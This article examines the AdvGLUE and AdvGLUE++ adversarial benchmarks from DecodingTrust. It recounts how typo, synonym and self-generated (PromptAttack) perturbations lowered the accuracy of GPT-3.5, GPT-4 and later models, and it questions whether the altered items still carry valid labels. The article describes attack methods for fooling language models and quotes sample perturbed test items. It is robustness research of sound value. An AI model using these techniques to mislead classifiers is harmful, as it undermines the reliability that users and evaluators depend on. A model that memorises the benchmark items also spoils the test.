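# AdvGLUE++ in DecodingTrust: how adversarial texts made against open models affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

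## Adversarial texts and the AdvGLUE benchmark

An adversarial text is an input altered to make a language model answer wrongly, though a human reader should still understand it the same way and give the same answer. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such texts on the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, an existing collection of adversarial texts. Both models lost much more accuracy on AdvGLUE++, a new set of 42,017 texts that the researchers made by attacking three smaller open models (Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B). On the texts made against Alpaca, GPT-4 averaged 56% accuracy and GPT-3.5 averaged 49%, compared with 78% and 67% on AdvGLUE.

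That fall counts against the models only if the altered texts still deserve their original answers. For AdvGLUE, there is fairly good evidence that they do, because paid reviewers read most of the texts before they were included.

### What an attack does

In one example from *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 had to label a sentence as positive or negative. Replacing the word "experienced" with "skilled" changed its answer from right to wrong. In another, GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from a second. Misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" changed its correct "no" to a "yes".

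The idea comes from research on images, where an attacker can change a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable, so a definition for text has to state what must stay the same. They list meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. A change can preserve some of these and not others. In Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, spelling "summer's" as "5umm3r's" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "winter's" keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. Meaning matters most for a classification test, since the correct answer normally depends on it.

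These attacks cause misclassification. For example, GPT-4 might label a negative film review positive, which is wrong but not forbidden. A jailbreak instead seeks output that the model's developer has forbidden. Microsoft Research's post *DecodingTrust* describes jailbreaking prompts as maliciously designed to get past a model's security measures. Resistance to one kind of attack does not carry over to the other. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, but the same project found it more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely.

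Scoring also differs between adversarial texts and attacks on text generators. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into attacks on machine learning, contrasts simply counting misclassifications with attacks on text generators, where people must judge how harmful the output is. With adversarial texts, a program compares the model's answer with a stored label, which takes little effort and is exact, provided the label is still right.

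### The tasks

AdvGLUE uses five of the nine English language-understanding tasks in GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled. One of the five, MNLI, has two parts with separate scores, so there are six columns of scores.

| Task | What the model must decide | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 2: positive, negative | "this clever idea is far less funny than the original": negative |
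| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 2: yes, no | "Is Alfred Kennedy an analyst?" and "Is Alfred Kennedy becoming an analyst?": no |
| MNLI | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither | 3: entailment, contradiction, neutral | A model appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*; she lives in Italy: neutral |
| MNLI-mm | The same, on kinds of text that the training data lack ("mismatched") | 3: as for MNLI | The letter came on Monday; the letter never came (an invented pair): contradiction |
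| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 2: yes, no | On what day was the Super Bowl? The Champ Bowl was on August 18th, 1991: no |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2: entailment, not entailment | A man became a boxing referee in 1964 and later refereed the fight in which Tyson bit Holyfield's ear; Tyson bit the ear in 1964: not entailment |

An appendix table in *DecodingTrust* lists three classes for QQP, which looks like a mistake. QQP has two classes in GLUE, the AdvGLUE test set contains only two labels for it (297 pairs "not equivalent" and 125 "equivalent"), and the prompt given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked for exactly "yes" or "no". The number of classes affects how to interpret a low score, because random guessing gets about half the answers right on a two-class task but only a third on MNLI, which has three. On AdvGLUE's version of QQP, a model that always answered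 "no" would score 70%.

### Measuring the damage

Suppose an attacker takes 100 unaltered benchmark sentences, called source sentences, and rewrites each one until a model on the attacker's own computer gets it wrong. The attacker can query this model, the surrogate, or look inside it, which may be impossible with the target, the model the attacker wants to fool. The attacker then gives the 100 rewritten sentences to the target. The target had answered 90 of the source sentences correctly, but it answers only 60 of the rewritten ones correctly.

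The target's benign accuracy, its share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, is 90%. Its robust accuracy, the same share on adversarial texts, is 60%, so the performance drop is 30 percentage points. A text made against a surrogate transfers if it also makes a different model answer wrongly, and here 40 of the 100 texts transferred. The surrogate's own robust accuracy on the set is zero only because the attacker continued until the surrogate answered every text wrongly.

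*DecodingTrust* defines attack success rate as one minus robust accuracy, so in the example it is 40%. This slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the target had already got 10 of the source sentences wrong. If it gets the same 10 wrong after the rewriting, the attack spoiled 30 of the 90 correct answers, or 33%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) calculate the rate this second way in *Adversarial GLUE*, the paper that introduced AdvGLUE, with only the originally correct answers in the denominator. Morris and colleagues use the term for the share of inputs for which an attack finds a successful text. Success rates from these papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

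By default, *DecodingTrust* scores a refusal, or an answer that the prompt did not offer, as an error. GPT-4 sometimes called a sentence "neutral" when its only options were positive and negative. This response fails to follow the instructions, but it is a milder error than calling a negative review positive.

### How AdvGLUE's makers built it

Wang and colleagues started with GLUE's development sets, taking 1,000 items from each of the larger tasks and all the items from SST-2 and RTE. They applied 14 attack methods. Five change single words with typos, synonyms or other substitutions. Three change the sentence's syntax, and two add distracting text, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other four are sets of examples that people wrote by hand or generated from templates.

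A word-level attack needs a surrogate model to test changes on. The researchers used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all trained on the GLUE tasks. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models used mostly to classify text, whereas GPT-4 generates it. A typical attack finds the words that most affect the surrogate's answer and replaces them until the answer changes. In one SST-2 sentence, replacing "bubble" with "bybble" changed the answer from positive to negative. Such attacks appeared to work extremely well. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, changed 95% of the SST-2 answers that the surrogates had originally got right.

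Then came the filters. A text made against one surrogate had to fool the other two as well, or the researchers discarded it. This was meant to leave weaknesses that several models share, and not the quirks of one. Next they dropped every word-level text in which more than 15% of the words had changed. In a sentence of twenty words the rule allows three changes, and in a sentence of six it allows none. It is a crude measure of faithfulness, because a single word can reverse a verdict and a dozen typos may leave it alone. (For the syntactic attacks they used an automatic score of similarity in meaning, and kept the texts closest to their sources.)

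The remaining texts went to annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. To qualify, workers had to label 20 ordinary GLUE items with at least 85% accuracy. Between 33 and 70 out of 100 workers qualified, depending on the task. Five annotators judged each altered text, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed and their answer matched the label of the source sentence.

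AdvGLUE's annotators did not vet the distracting additions or the human-written examples, because Wang and colleagues regarded these as valid by definition or as already checked by earlier annotators. They make up 1,760 of the 4,978 items in the final test set, a little over a third.

The finished set was still hard for models after human checking. ELECTRA, which was not used to make the texts, averaged 93 on GLUE and 42 on AdvGLUE.

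### The 10% that survived

Only about 10% of the generated texts remained at the end, with four annotators agreeing on the original label. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of adversarial texts either change the meaning or mislead human readers too. Their own breakdown does not fully support this, because most of the losses occurred before anyone saw the texts, as the averages for the five word-level attacks show. The last column can be calculated from the others.

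| Task | Failed to fool the other surrogates | Over 15% of words changed | Rejected by annotators | Survived | Pass rate among texts that annotators saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 47% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 32% |

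A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa is a weak attack, though its label may still be correct. Only the last column bears on whether labels are correct. It shows that people rejected between 53% and 71% of the texts that had passed both automatic filters.

Some of those rejections would have happened even without the alterations. When the qualified workers labelled 100 ordinary items per task, their majority vote differed from the official label on 5% to 15% of them, and the rule for altered texts was stricter than a majority. But this accounts for only a small part of the loss. The annotators also agreed with one another less on altered texts. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.74 on ordinary items. On the altered texts, before the rejects were removed, the task averages were between 0.11 and 0.38.

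This is a serious problem for any set of adversarial texts that people have not checked. If an attack changes what a sentence means, a model that reads it correctly gives the new answer and is marked wrong. An attack may also leave the sentence so unclear that it has no right answer. Robust accuracy then comes out too low, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the model. Automatic filters like AdvGLUE's do not solve this, and the transfer filter might even make it worse. A swap that turns praise into blame should change the answer of every competent model, so it will look like an attack that transfers well.

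Morris and colleagues found the same problem using a different method. They showed people pairs of original and altered passages and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the model that then called the review negative was arguably right. The researchers tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar until judges, on average, roughly agreed that the meaning was preserved. Its success rate on three sets of reviews then fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

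The share of texts that annotators passed depended heavily on the kind of attack. In AdvGLUE, they passed 46% to 78% of the typo-based texts they reviewed from an attack called TextBugger, depending on the task, but only 22% to 43% of TextFooler's synonym swaps. People can usually recognize the original word in a misspelling, but with a badly chosen synonym they have only the new word to go on.

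## How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

The published scores clearly show that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and that both did far worse on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. *DecodingTrust*'s claims about how much accuracy each model lost and which surrogate's texts transfer best are less certain, and one of its most striking figures appears to come from four texts.

### The set-up

Wang and colleagues tested fixed versions of the two models, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, so that OpenAI's later updates could not affect the results. The tests were zero-shot, meaning each prompt described the task and the permitted answers but included no solved examples. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, so the same prompt should produce the same or nearly the same answer every time.

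DecodingTrust tested three prompt templates on AdvGLUE. Template 1 had a short task description and the standard system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's message), "You are a helpful assistant." Template 2 described the task more fully. Template 3 used the short description but added a warning to the system prompt that an adversary might have inserted typos, grammatical errors or synonyms, and that the model should try to ignore them. The scores below are for template 1 unless another is named.

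### Scores on AdvGLUE

GPT-4 averaged 78.18% on AdvGLUE and GPT-3.5 averaged 67.37%. These averages weight the six columns of scores equally, regardless of how many texts each column contains. On the corresponding unaltered GLUE sentences, GPT-4 averaged 87.61% and GPT-3.5 averaged 79.14%, so their scores dropped by 9.43 and 11.77 points. Wang and colleagues give GPT-4's drop as 8.97, which is the correct figure for template 2 and was probably entered in the wrong row. On QQP, the alterations did not lower GPT-4's score, which was 92.18% on the altered pairs and 91.87% on the unaltered ones.

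Warning the models about attacks made little difference. GPT-4's average rose from 78.18% to 78.41%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 67.37% to 64.06%. The warning may even have confused GPT-3.5, because the share of its answers outside the permitted options rose from 2.12% to 9.82%. Template 2, which gives a fuller description, lowered the averages to 74.75% and 63.24%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by about as much, so it made the models worse at the task without much changing their resistance to attack. Most of GPT-3.5's drop came from QQP, where its accuracy fell by about 25 points on both altered and unaltered questions.

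A separate test gives some reason to trust GPT-3.5's score. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, on the 576 items of AdvGLUE's public development set. Its accuracy averaged 70.1% over five tasks (they left out MNLI-mm). The DecodingTrust scores on the same tasks, from the much larger test set, average 70.2%. The averages are this close partly by luck, because the MNLI scores differ by ten points, but the general level seems right.

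The best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard averaged 65.77%, about the same as GPT-3.5 and 12 points below GPT-4. Its accuracy also fell far more than either GPT model's, dropping 26.89 points from 92.66%.

This comparison favors the GPT models. Every word-level text in AdvGLUE had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa models trained on GLUE. The leaderboard does not give the architecture of its top entry, but most of the entries below it are BERT, RoBERTa or close relatives, also trained on GLUE. The top entry is probably similar, in which case it was tested on texts selected because they fooled models like it, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not. However, the texts also work to some extent on models less closely related to BERT and RoBERTa. ELECTRA's 42% was lower than the 50% that Wang and colleagues recorded for a newly trained RoBERTa in the AdvGLUE paper.

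Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, trained a small specialized model with 436 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on sentences that a second model kept altering during training. The small model got 80.1% on the development set, ten points more than ChatGPT, which they list at 175 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the same model got 66.9%. GPT-4's 78.18% is for the test set, so these results don't show whether the small model would have beaten GPT-4.

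Both models also made fewer errors on AdvGLUE's word-level texts than on those with altered syntax or added distractions. Averaged across tasks, the error rates were 19.8% and 31.6% for GPT-4, and 27.5% and about 40% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's biggest advantage was on the examples that people wrote, where it got 19.6% wrong and GPT-3.5 got 40.8% wrong.

### Scores on AdvGLUE++

AdvGLUE++ contains only word-level attacks, the kind that had troubled GPT-4 relatively little. Even so, accuracy fell steeply.

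| Texts | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 drop (points) | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.18% | 9.43 | 67.37% | 11.77 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 55.64% | 31.97 | 49.23% | 29.91 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 58.99% | 28.61 | 50.42% | 28.72 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 63.34% | 24.26 | 59.73% | 19.41 |

GPT-4 kept the higher average on all three sets, but it lost more points than GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca and StableVicuna texts. It had more points to lose, since it led by 8.5 points on unaltered sentences. On the StableVicuna texts, its lead shrank to 3.6 points. On the Alpaca texts, GPT-4 lost a smaller share of its original accuracy than GPT-3.5 did (36% versus 38%), even though it lost more points. These figures don't clearly show that either model is more robust.

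There are also large differences between tasks that the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table lists GPT-4's accuracy first and GPT-3.5's second, rounded to whole percentages.

| Texts | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | MNLI-mm | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 70 / 63 | 92 / 82 | 70 / 58 | 68 / 53 | 80 / 67 | 89 / 82 |
| Alpaca | 77 / 65 | 23 / 25 | 66 / 53 | 62 / 52 | 58 / 54 | 49 / 46 |
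| Vicuna | 85 / 73 | 69 / 71 | 47 / 23 | 31 / 20 | 76 / 71 | 45 / 45 |
| StableVicuna | 79 / 71 | 51 / 56 | 71 / 63 | 62 / 53 | 65 / 60 | 52 / 56 |

Both models scored higher on the film reviews (SST-2) in AdvGLUE++ than on those in AdvGLUE, whichever surrogate the attack had used, so the new texts are not harder on every task. QQP and RTE account for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-4's average on AdvGLUE and its average on the Alpaca texts. On RTE, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 23% on the Alpaca version of QQP, far below guessing, so its answers there tended to be the opposite of the stored labels. This could mean that the attack was very effective or that many labels are wrong.

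### Where the drops start from

The AdvGLUE++ drops appear to use the same baseline for every set, although Wang and colleagues say they measured them from the models' accuracy on the corresponding unaltered sentences. Adding GPT-4's drop back to its accuracy gives 55.64 + 31.97 = 87.61 for Alpaca, and the Vicuna and StableVicuna figures also add up to 87.6. For GPT-3.5, all three sums are 79.14. These sums are the models' benign accuracies from the AdvGLUE test.

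AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ draw on the same pool of GLUE sentences, but in different proportions. QNLI, for example, supplied at most 1,000 source sentences, from which the attacks on StableVicuna produced 7,734 texts. Some sentences must therefore count many times, while others may have produced no texts.

This could make a large difference, because an attack probably succeeds most easily on sentences that the surrogate only just got right, and some of those will also be difficult for GPT-4. If GPT-4 gets only 75% of the source sentences behind the Alpaca texts right, for example, the alterations lowered its accuracy by 19 points, not 32. The 75% is hypothetical, and the true figure might be close to 87.61%, but the published drops cannot rule out a figure that low. The comparison between the two models' drops has the same weakness, since their accuracies on the actual source sentences might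 differ by more or less than 8.5 points.

### The 100% success rate

Wang and colleagues highlight two results for individual attacks. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with others that BERT predicts from the context, had a 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 on the MNLI-mm texts made against Vicuna. SemAttack, which looks for replacements close to the original words in the surrogate's internal representation, had an 89.2% success rate against GPT-4 on the QQP texts made against Alpaca.

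The paper does not list the number of texts per attack. It does give the total for each task and surrogate, which is 502 for MNLI-mm and Vicuna, and the rest can be inferred from the percentages. TextBugger's success rates in this group were 38.46% on GPT-4 and 76.92% on GPT-3.5, which are 5 and 10 out of 13. TextFooler's rates fit 17 texts, and those of SememePSO, which takes its substitutes from a database of word meanings, fit 11. SemAttack's rates were 68.93% and 79.87%, and the only number of texts up to 502 that can produce both is 457. That leaves four for BERT-ATTACK. (Multiples such as 26 or 34 would also fit some of the smaller groups, but they would push the total above 502.)

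| Attack | Texts (inferred) | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| TextFooler | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SememePSO | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| SemAttack | 457 | 315 | 365 |
| Total | 502 | 344 | 403 |

By these counts, GPT-4 gave 158 right answers out of 502 (31.47%) and GPT-3.5 gave 99 (19.72%). These percentages exactly match the accuracies that the paper reports for this group. The counts are inferred from published tables, but the match makes them very unlikely to be wrong.

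The 100% success rate is four texts out of four, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 100%. GPT-4 got two of the same four texts right. In the paper's table of average success rates, however, those four texts count as much as SemAttack's 457.

The 89.2% is much more reliable because it rests on a larger sample. The same method gives about 347 wrong answers on 389 texts, and the inferred counts for all five attacks reproduce both models' QQP accuracies to within 0.01 points. The four attacks other than SemAttack also contributed to GPT-4's 23% accuracy on this task, with a combined success rate of about 70%. TextFooler, which the paper names as the most transferable attack from Vicuna, also came first on the larger QQP and QNLI groups, so that ranking does not depend only on small samples.

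The recount also reveals a probable printing error. For the MNLI-mm texts made against Alpaca, the paper lists SemAttack's success rate as 52.22% on GPT-4 and 40.19% on GPT-3.5, but these numbers are consistent with the published accuracies only if they are swapped. The corresponding QNLI numbers also appear to be reversed, since the table's average for each model is correct only after both swaps.

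### Which surrogate's texts transfer best

Wang and colleagues conclude that texts made against Alpaca transfer best, because both models had their lowest averages on them. This ranking depends on a single column, QQP. Over the other five columns, GPT-4 averages 62.1% on the Alpaca texts and 57.0% on the Vicuna texts, and GPT-3.5 averages 54.1% and 46.4%, so both models do worse on the Vicuna texts.

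Leaving out QQP is no more correct than including it. Without QQP, Vicuna's texts transfer best largely because of the two MNLI columns, which contain only 1,339 of the 12,124 Vicuna texts. Other reasonable ways to average the scores also give conflicting results. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy under four of them, all calculated from the published figures. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

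| Method of averaging | Alpaca | Vicuna | StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six columns equally (as published) | 55.6% | 59.0% | 63.3% |
| Five columns equally, without QQP | 62.1% | 57.0% | 65.8% |
| Each attack equally within each column | 57.0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Every text equally | 59.4% | 68.3% | 62.4% |

Alpaca's texts transfer best by two of these methods and Vicuna's by the other two. Vicuna's texts rank last if every text counts equally, because nearly half of them are QQP pairs, on which GPT-4 did fairly well. The safest reading is that texts from all three surrogates transferred, but that the surrogates' ranking depends on the method used.

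Even a stable ranking would not explain why the texts transfer, because Alpaca and Vicuna differ in both size and training. Alpaca has 7 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from data that GPT-3.5 had generated, while Vicuna has 13 billion parameters and learned from conversations that chatbot users had shared. Alpaca's texts lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by about the same amount. If Alpaca had picked up GPT-3.5's weaknesses from its training data, one might expect its texts to hurt GPT-3.5 more.

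Vicuna and StableVicuna come closest to a controlled comparison, because StableVicuna is Vicuna with further training on human feedback. But the texts made against them differ too much in composition for the comparison to be controlled. The attacks produced 2,703 QNLI texts against Vicuna and 7,734 against StableVicuna, and 5,701 and 4,602 QQP texts, respectively. The mix of attacks also varies between surrogates. By the recount, SemAttack supplied about 70% of the MNLI-mm texts for Alpaca, 91% for Vicuna and 95% for StableVicuna. To find out what makes texts transfer, researchers would have to change one feature of the surrogate at a time and keep the source sentences and the mix of attacks the same.

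## Whether the wrong answers show a weakness in the models

AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the word-level texts they read, because the original labels no longer clearly fitted. DecodingTrust describes no such check for AdvGLUE++. The paper states that the attacks preserve meaning, but that is only their goal.

Some AdvGLUE++ labels are almost certainly wrong, but it is harder to say how many, because the relevant studies compared scores and did not have people relabel the texts. Their results suggest that wrong labels account for a good part of the errors on QQP and RTE, and for much less of those on film reviews.

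### Nine wrong answers out of ten

GPT-4's strangest score is 10.8%, on the QQP pairs that SemAttack made against Alpaca. It nearly always gave the opposite of the stored label, whereas confusion alone should have produced a score closer to 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 11.1%, a difference of about one pair in almost 400.

Each model missed about 89% of the texts, so both must have missed the same text in at least 78% of cases. Few of these errors can be answers outside the permitted options, since such answers made up 0.8% of GPT-4's answers on the Alpaca texts and 3.6% of GPT-3.5's. So on most texts, the two models gave the same answer, and it differed from the label.

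A successful attack could also explain the below-chance scores, since Alpaca should get almost none of these texts right. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share Alpaca's weaknesses, the same words will push them toward the same wrong answers, and their scores will fall below chance too. A below-chance score is therefore not enough to show that the labels are wrong.

But an attack can also make QQP labels wrong unusually easily. In an invented example, "How can I learn to cook?" and "What is the best way to learn cooking?" are labeled "duplicate". If an attack replaces "cook" with "bake", the questions no longer mean the same thing, and a careful reader should now answer no. Almost all the labels that become wrong this way are "duplicate" labels, because changing a word in two unrelated questions will hardly ever make them equivalent.

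For broken duplicates alone to explain a score of 10.8%, at least 89% of the pairs must have started as duplicates, and the attack must have broken at least 89% of those. Both numbers are high. Only 30% of the QQP pairs in AdvGLUE's test set are duplicates, and AdvGLUE's annotators rejected 68% of the altered QQP pairs they read, not 89%. (AdvGLUE++ had no limit on how many words an attack could change, so its rate of damage may well be higher.)

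The attack itself could have produced a set in which nearly all items had the same correct label. An attack normally starts from items that the surrogate model gets right. If Alpaca labeled nearly every question pair a duplicate, nearly all the pairs it got right would be duplicates, and nearly all the altered pairs would carry that label. A model that labels two questions as different whenever they look mismatched would then score close to zero.

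SemAttack's results against the other surrogates fit this idea. GPT-4 missed 89% of the QQP pairs made against Alpaca, 59% of those made against StableVicuna and 26% of those made against Vicuna. GPT-3.5 missed 89%, 54% and 24%. The scores depend far more on which surrogate the attack used than on which GPT model classified the texts. GPT-4 was six points better than GPT-3.5 on unaltered QQP pairs, but it had no advantage here. Either different proportions of duplicates in the three sets or real differences in how well the attacks transfer would explain this pattern.

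In the attacks on Alpaca, GPT-4 missed 51% of the QQP pairs with TextBugger's typos, but 70% to 77% of the pairs from the three other attacks that replace whole words. AdvGLUE's annotators also accepted typos more often than synonym swaps. This is again suggestive, but typos may just be easier for a model to undo.

The most plausible explanation is that the set contains mostly duplicate pairs, the swaps made many of them no longer duplicates, and the models also made some real mistakes. Counting errors separately for each stored label would test the first claim, and reading a few dozen pairs would test the second.

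### PromptAttack's much lower figure

*An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested AdvGLUE++ on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version DecodingTrust used, and found an average attack success rate of 6.64%. DecodingTrust's error rates for GPT-3.5 were between 40% and 51%, depending on the surrogate, and averaged 47%.

The researchers were comparing AdvGLUE++ with their own attack, PromptAttack, which gives a model a sentence and its correct label, then asks it to rewrite the sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the model will misclassify it. Each request includes one of nine instructions, such as "change at most two letters". The best version of PromptAttack succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-3.5. The researchers' attack would look better if the older sets did poorly, so it matters exactly how they counted.

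They applied a fidelity filter, which rejects adversarial texts that differ too much from the source sentence. For AdvGLUE++, they used AdvGLUE's old limit of 15% of words changed. They replaced each rejected text with its source sentence. Like AdvGLUE's makers, they excluded items that the model had already got wrong from the attack success rate. Rejected texts still counted as failed attacks, because the model received the source sentence, which it had already answered correctly.

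The published figure of 6.64% is *p* × *s*, where *p* is the share of texts that pass the filter and *s* is the success rate among those. The error rate on faithful texts is *s* alone. If half the texts passed, *s* would be 13%. If 17% passed, it would be 39%, the average that Xu and colleagues found with no filter. They do not report *p*. In AdvGLUE, between 31% and 58% of the texts checked against the same word limit met it, depending on the task. If AdvGLUE++ is similar, *s* is roughly 11% to 21%, but that is a guess based on a different set of texts.

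The two sets of results have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other gives the share of successful attacks that stayed within the word limit.

| Task | Success rate without filter | Success rate with filter | Share of successes within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 28.26% | 5.24% | 19% |
| QQP | 37.62% | 8.68% | 23% |
| MNLI | 34.42% | 6.73% | 20% |
| MNLI-mm | 44.57% | 10.05% | 23% |
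| RTE | 51.78% | 4.17% | 8% |
| QNLI | 38.71% | 4.95% | 13% |
| Average | 39.23% | 6.64% | 17% |

About five out of six successful attacks on GPT-3.5 used texts that AdvGLUE's filtering would have removed before a person saw them. On RTE, the share was more than nine out of ten.

The filter also accounts for about 33 of the 40 percentage points between 47% and 6.64%, the gap from DecodingTrust. The other 8 or so come from leaving out items GPT-3.5 had already got wrong, and from differences in prompts and averaging. Xu and colleagues averaged over four kinds of prompt, two of which included solved examples, while DecodingTrust used no solved examples.

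Counting changed words is a crude test of meaning, however, so the filter's 33 points don't measure how many labels are bad. Xu and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two sentences are. At a threshold of 0.95 on QNLI, the success rate fell below 10% for both AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. People had checked most of AdvGLUE, so a filter that strict apparently removes many valid texts too.

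AdvGLUE++'s 6.64% also can't be fairly compared with the 25.51% reported for AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE had its heavily altered texts removed before publication, so those texts don't count as failures. Without the filter, AdvGLUE++ was harder for GPT-3.5 than AdvGLUE, as DecodingTrust had found.

Still, some of the discarded texts are unusable. Xu and colleagues print five from RTE. In one, "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" became "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green". Another was originally a sentence about an actor's part in a January episode of *Law & Order*. The altered version changes the month to September and no longer names the actor or the program, while January is unchanged in the other text of the pair. The original sentence follows from that text, but the altered one plainly does not, so "not entailment" is now the correct answer.

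The researchers picked these five from texts with very low BERTScores, so they show how bad texts in the set can be, but not how many are that bad. The RTE results suggest the same problem, though, because RTE had the highest success rate without the filter and the lowest with it.

### Evidence of a real weakness

Bad labels probably don't explain all the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 still changed some correct answers on texts within the word limit, and while the original label may no longer fit many of those texts, it is unlikely to be wrong for all of them.

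The two alterations that DecodingTrust prints, "skilled" and "uernlated", don't change the right answer. They show that GPT-4 could answer wrongly even after such an alteration, but they come from AdvGLUE, so they aren't evidence about the labels in AdvGLUE++.

PromptAttack offers better evidence that GPT-3.5 had a real weakness, even if AdvGLUE++ exaggerates it. One of its instructions is to add a short, meaningless handle such as "@kjdjq2" after the sentence. The handle is unlikely to change whether a film review is positive, yet this attack succeeded on 22% of the reviews that GPT-3.5 had classified correctly, and on 14% of items averaged over the tasks.

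PromptAttack also has label problems. In one example, a review that calls a film a "triple-espresso endurance challenge" became one that calls it "exhilarating". GPT-3.5 changed its answer from negative to positive, as many people would.

### Later versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI's updates did not steadily remove the weakness. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 when the task instructions, the questions, or both were altered. They used the language models T5, UL2 and Vicuna as surrogates to alter the instructions, and took the altered questions from AdvGLUE, not AdvGLUE++.

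They measured how much of its original accuracy each model lost. With altered questions and ordinary instructions, the March version lost 9.8% and the June version 13.9%. When they also altered the instructions, using Vicuna as the surrogate, the losses rose to 20.0% and 28.9%. In a 2024 version of the study, Liu and colleagues compared three releases on altered questions. On average over the five tasks, the June 2023 release lost 16%, the November 2023 release 21% and the January 2024 release 15%.

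The November release's results are also a reason to be cautious about low scores. It got 18.9% on unaltered film reviews, while the other two got 87% and 74%. It is more likely that it often answered in a form the scoring did not accept than that it mistook positive reviews for negative ones and vice versa.

The QQP results are the most useful here. On AdvGLUE's altered pairs, these versions of GPT-3.5 lost between 1% and 8% of their accuracy. On the AdvGLUE++ pairs made against Alpaca, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 71% lower than on ordinary QQP pairs. This gap would be expected if people had removed the broken pairs from AdvGLUE but not from AdvGLUE++. However, other differences could also explain some of the gap. AdvGLUE's attacks targeted older models, and most of its QQP pairs are not duplicates, which makes their labels hard to break.

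### Newer models still score near chance on two tasks

If the low scores come mainly from weak models, stronger models should do much better. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of models on AdvGLUE's 576 public development items and 38,054 texts from AdvGLUE++, and published scores by task for 20 of the models. Several of the models are small variants (their "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, and their "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5), so the results do not show what the strongest models can do.

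All 20 models averaged 10 to 21 points lower on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. The table shows eight of them, with averages that weight the five tasks equally.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | QQP in AdvGLUE++ | RTE in AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 68.9% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 83.3% | 67.1% | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2% | 60.5% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 64.0% | 55.3% | 52.8% |
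| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8% | 57.6% | 45.5% | 43.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.0% | 60.2% | 54.8% | 42.2% |

The gap is very uneven across tasks. These are the means for all 20 models, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Task | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69% (56–85%) | 76% (66–86%) |
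| QQP | 79% (68–87%) | 54% (46–61%) |
| MNLI | 64% (50–87%) | 47% (28–70%) |
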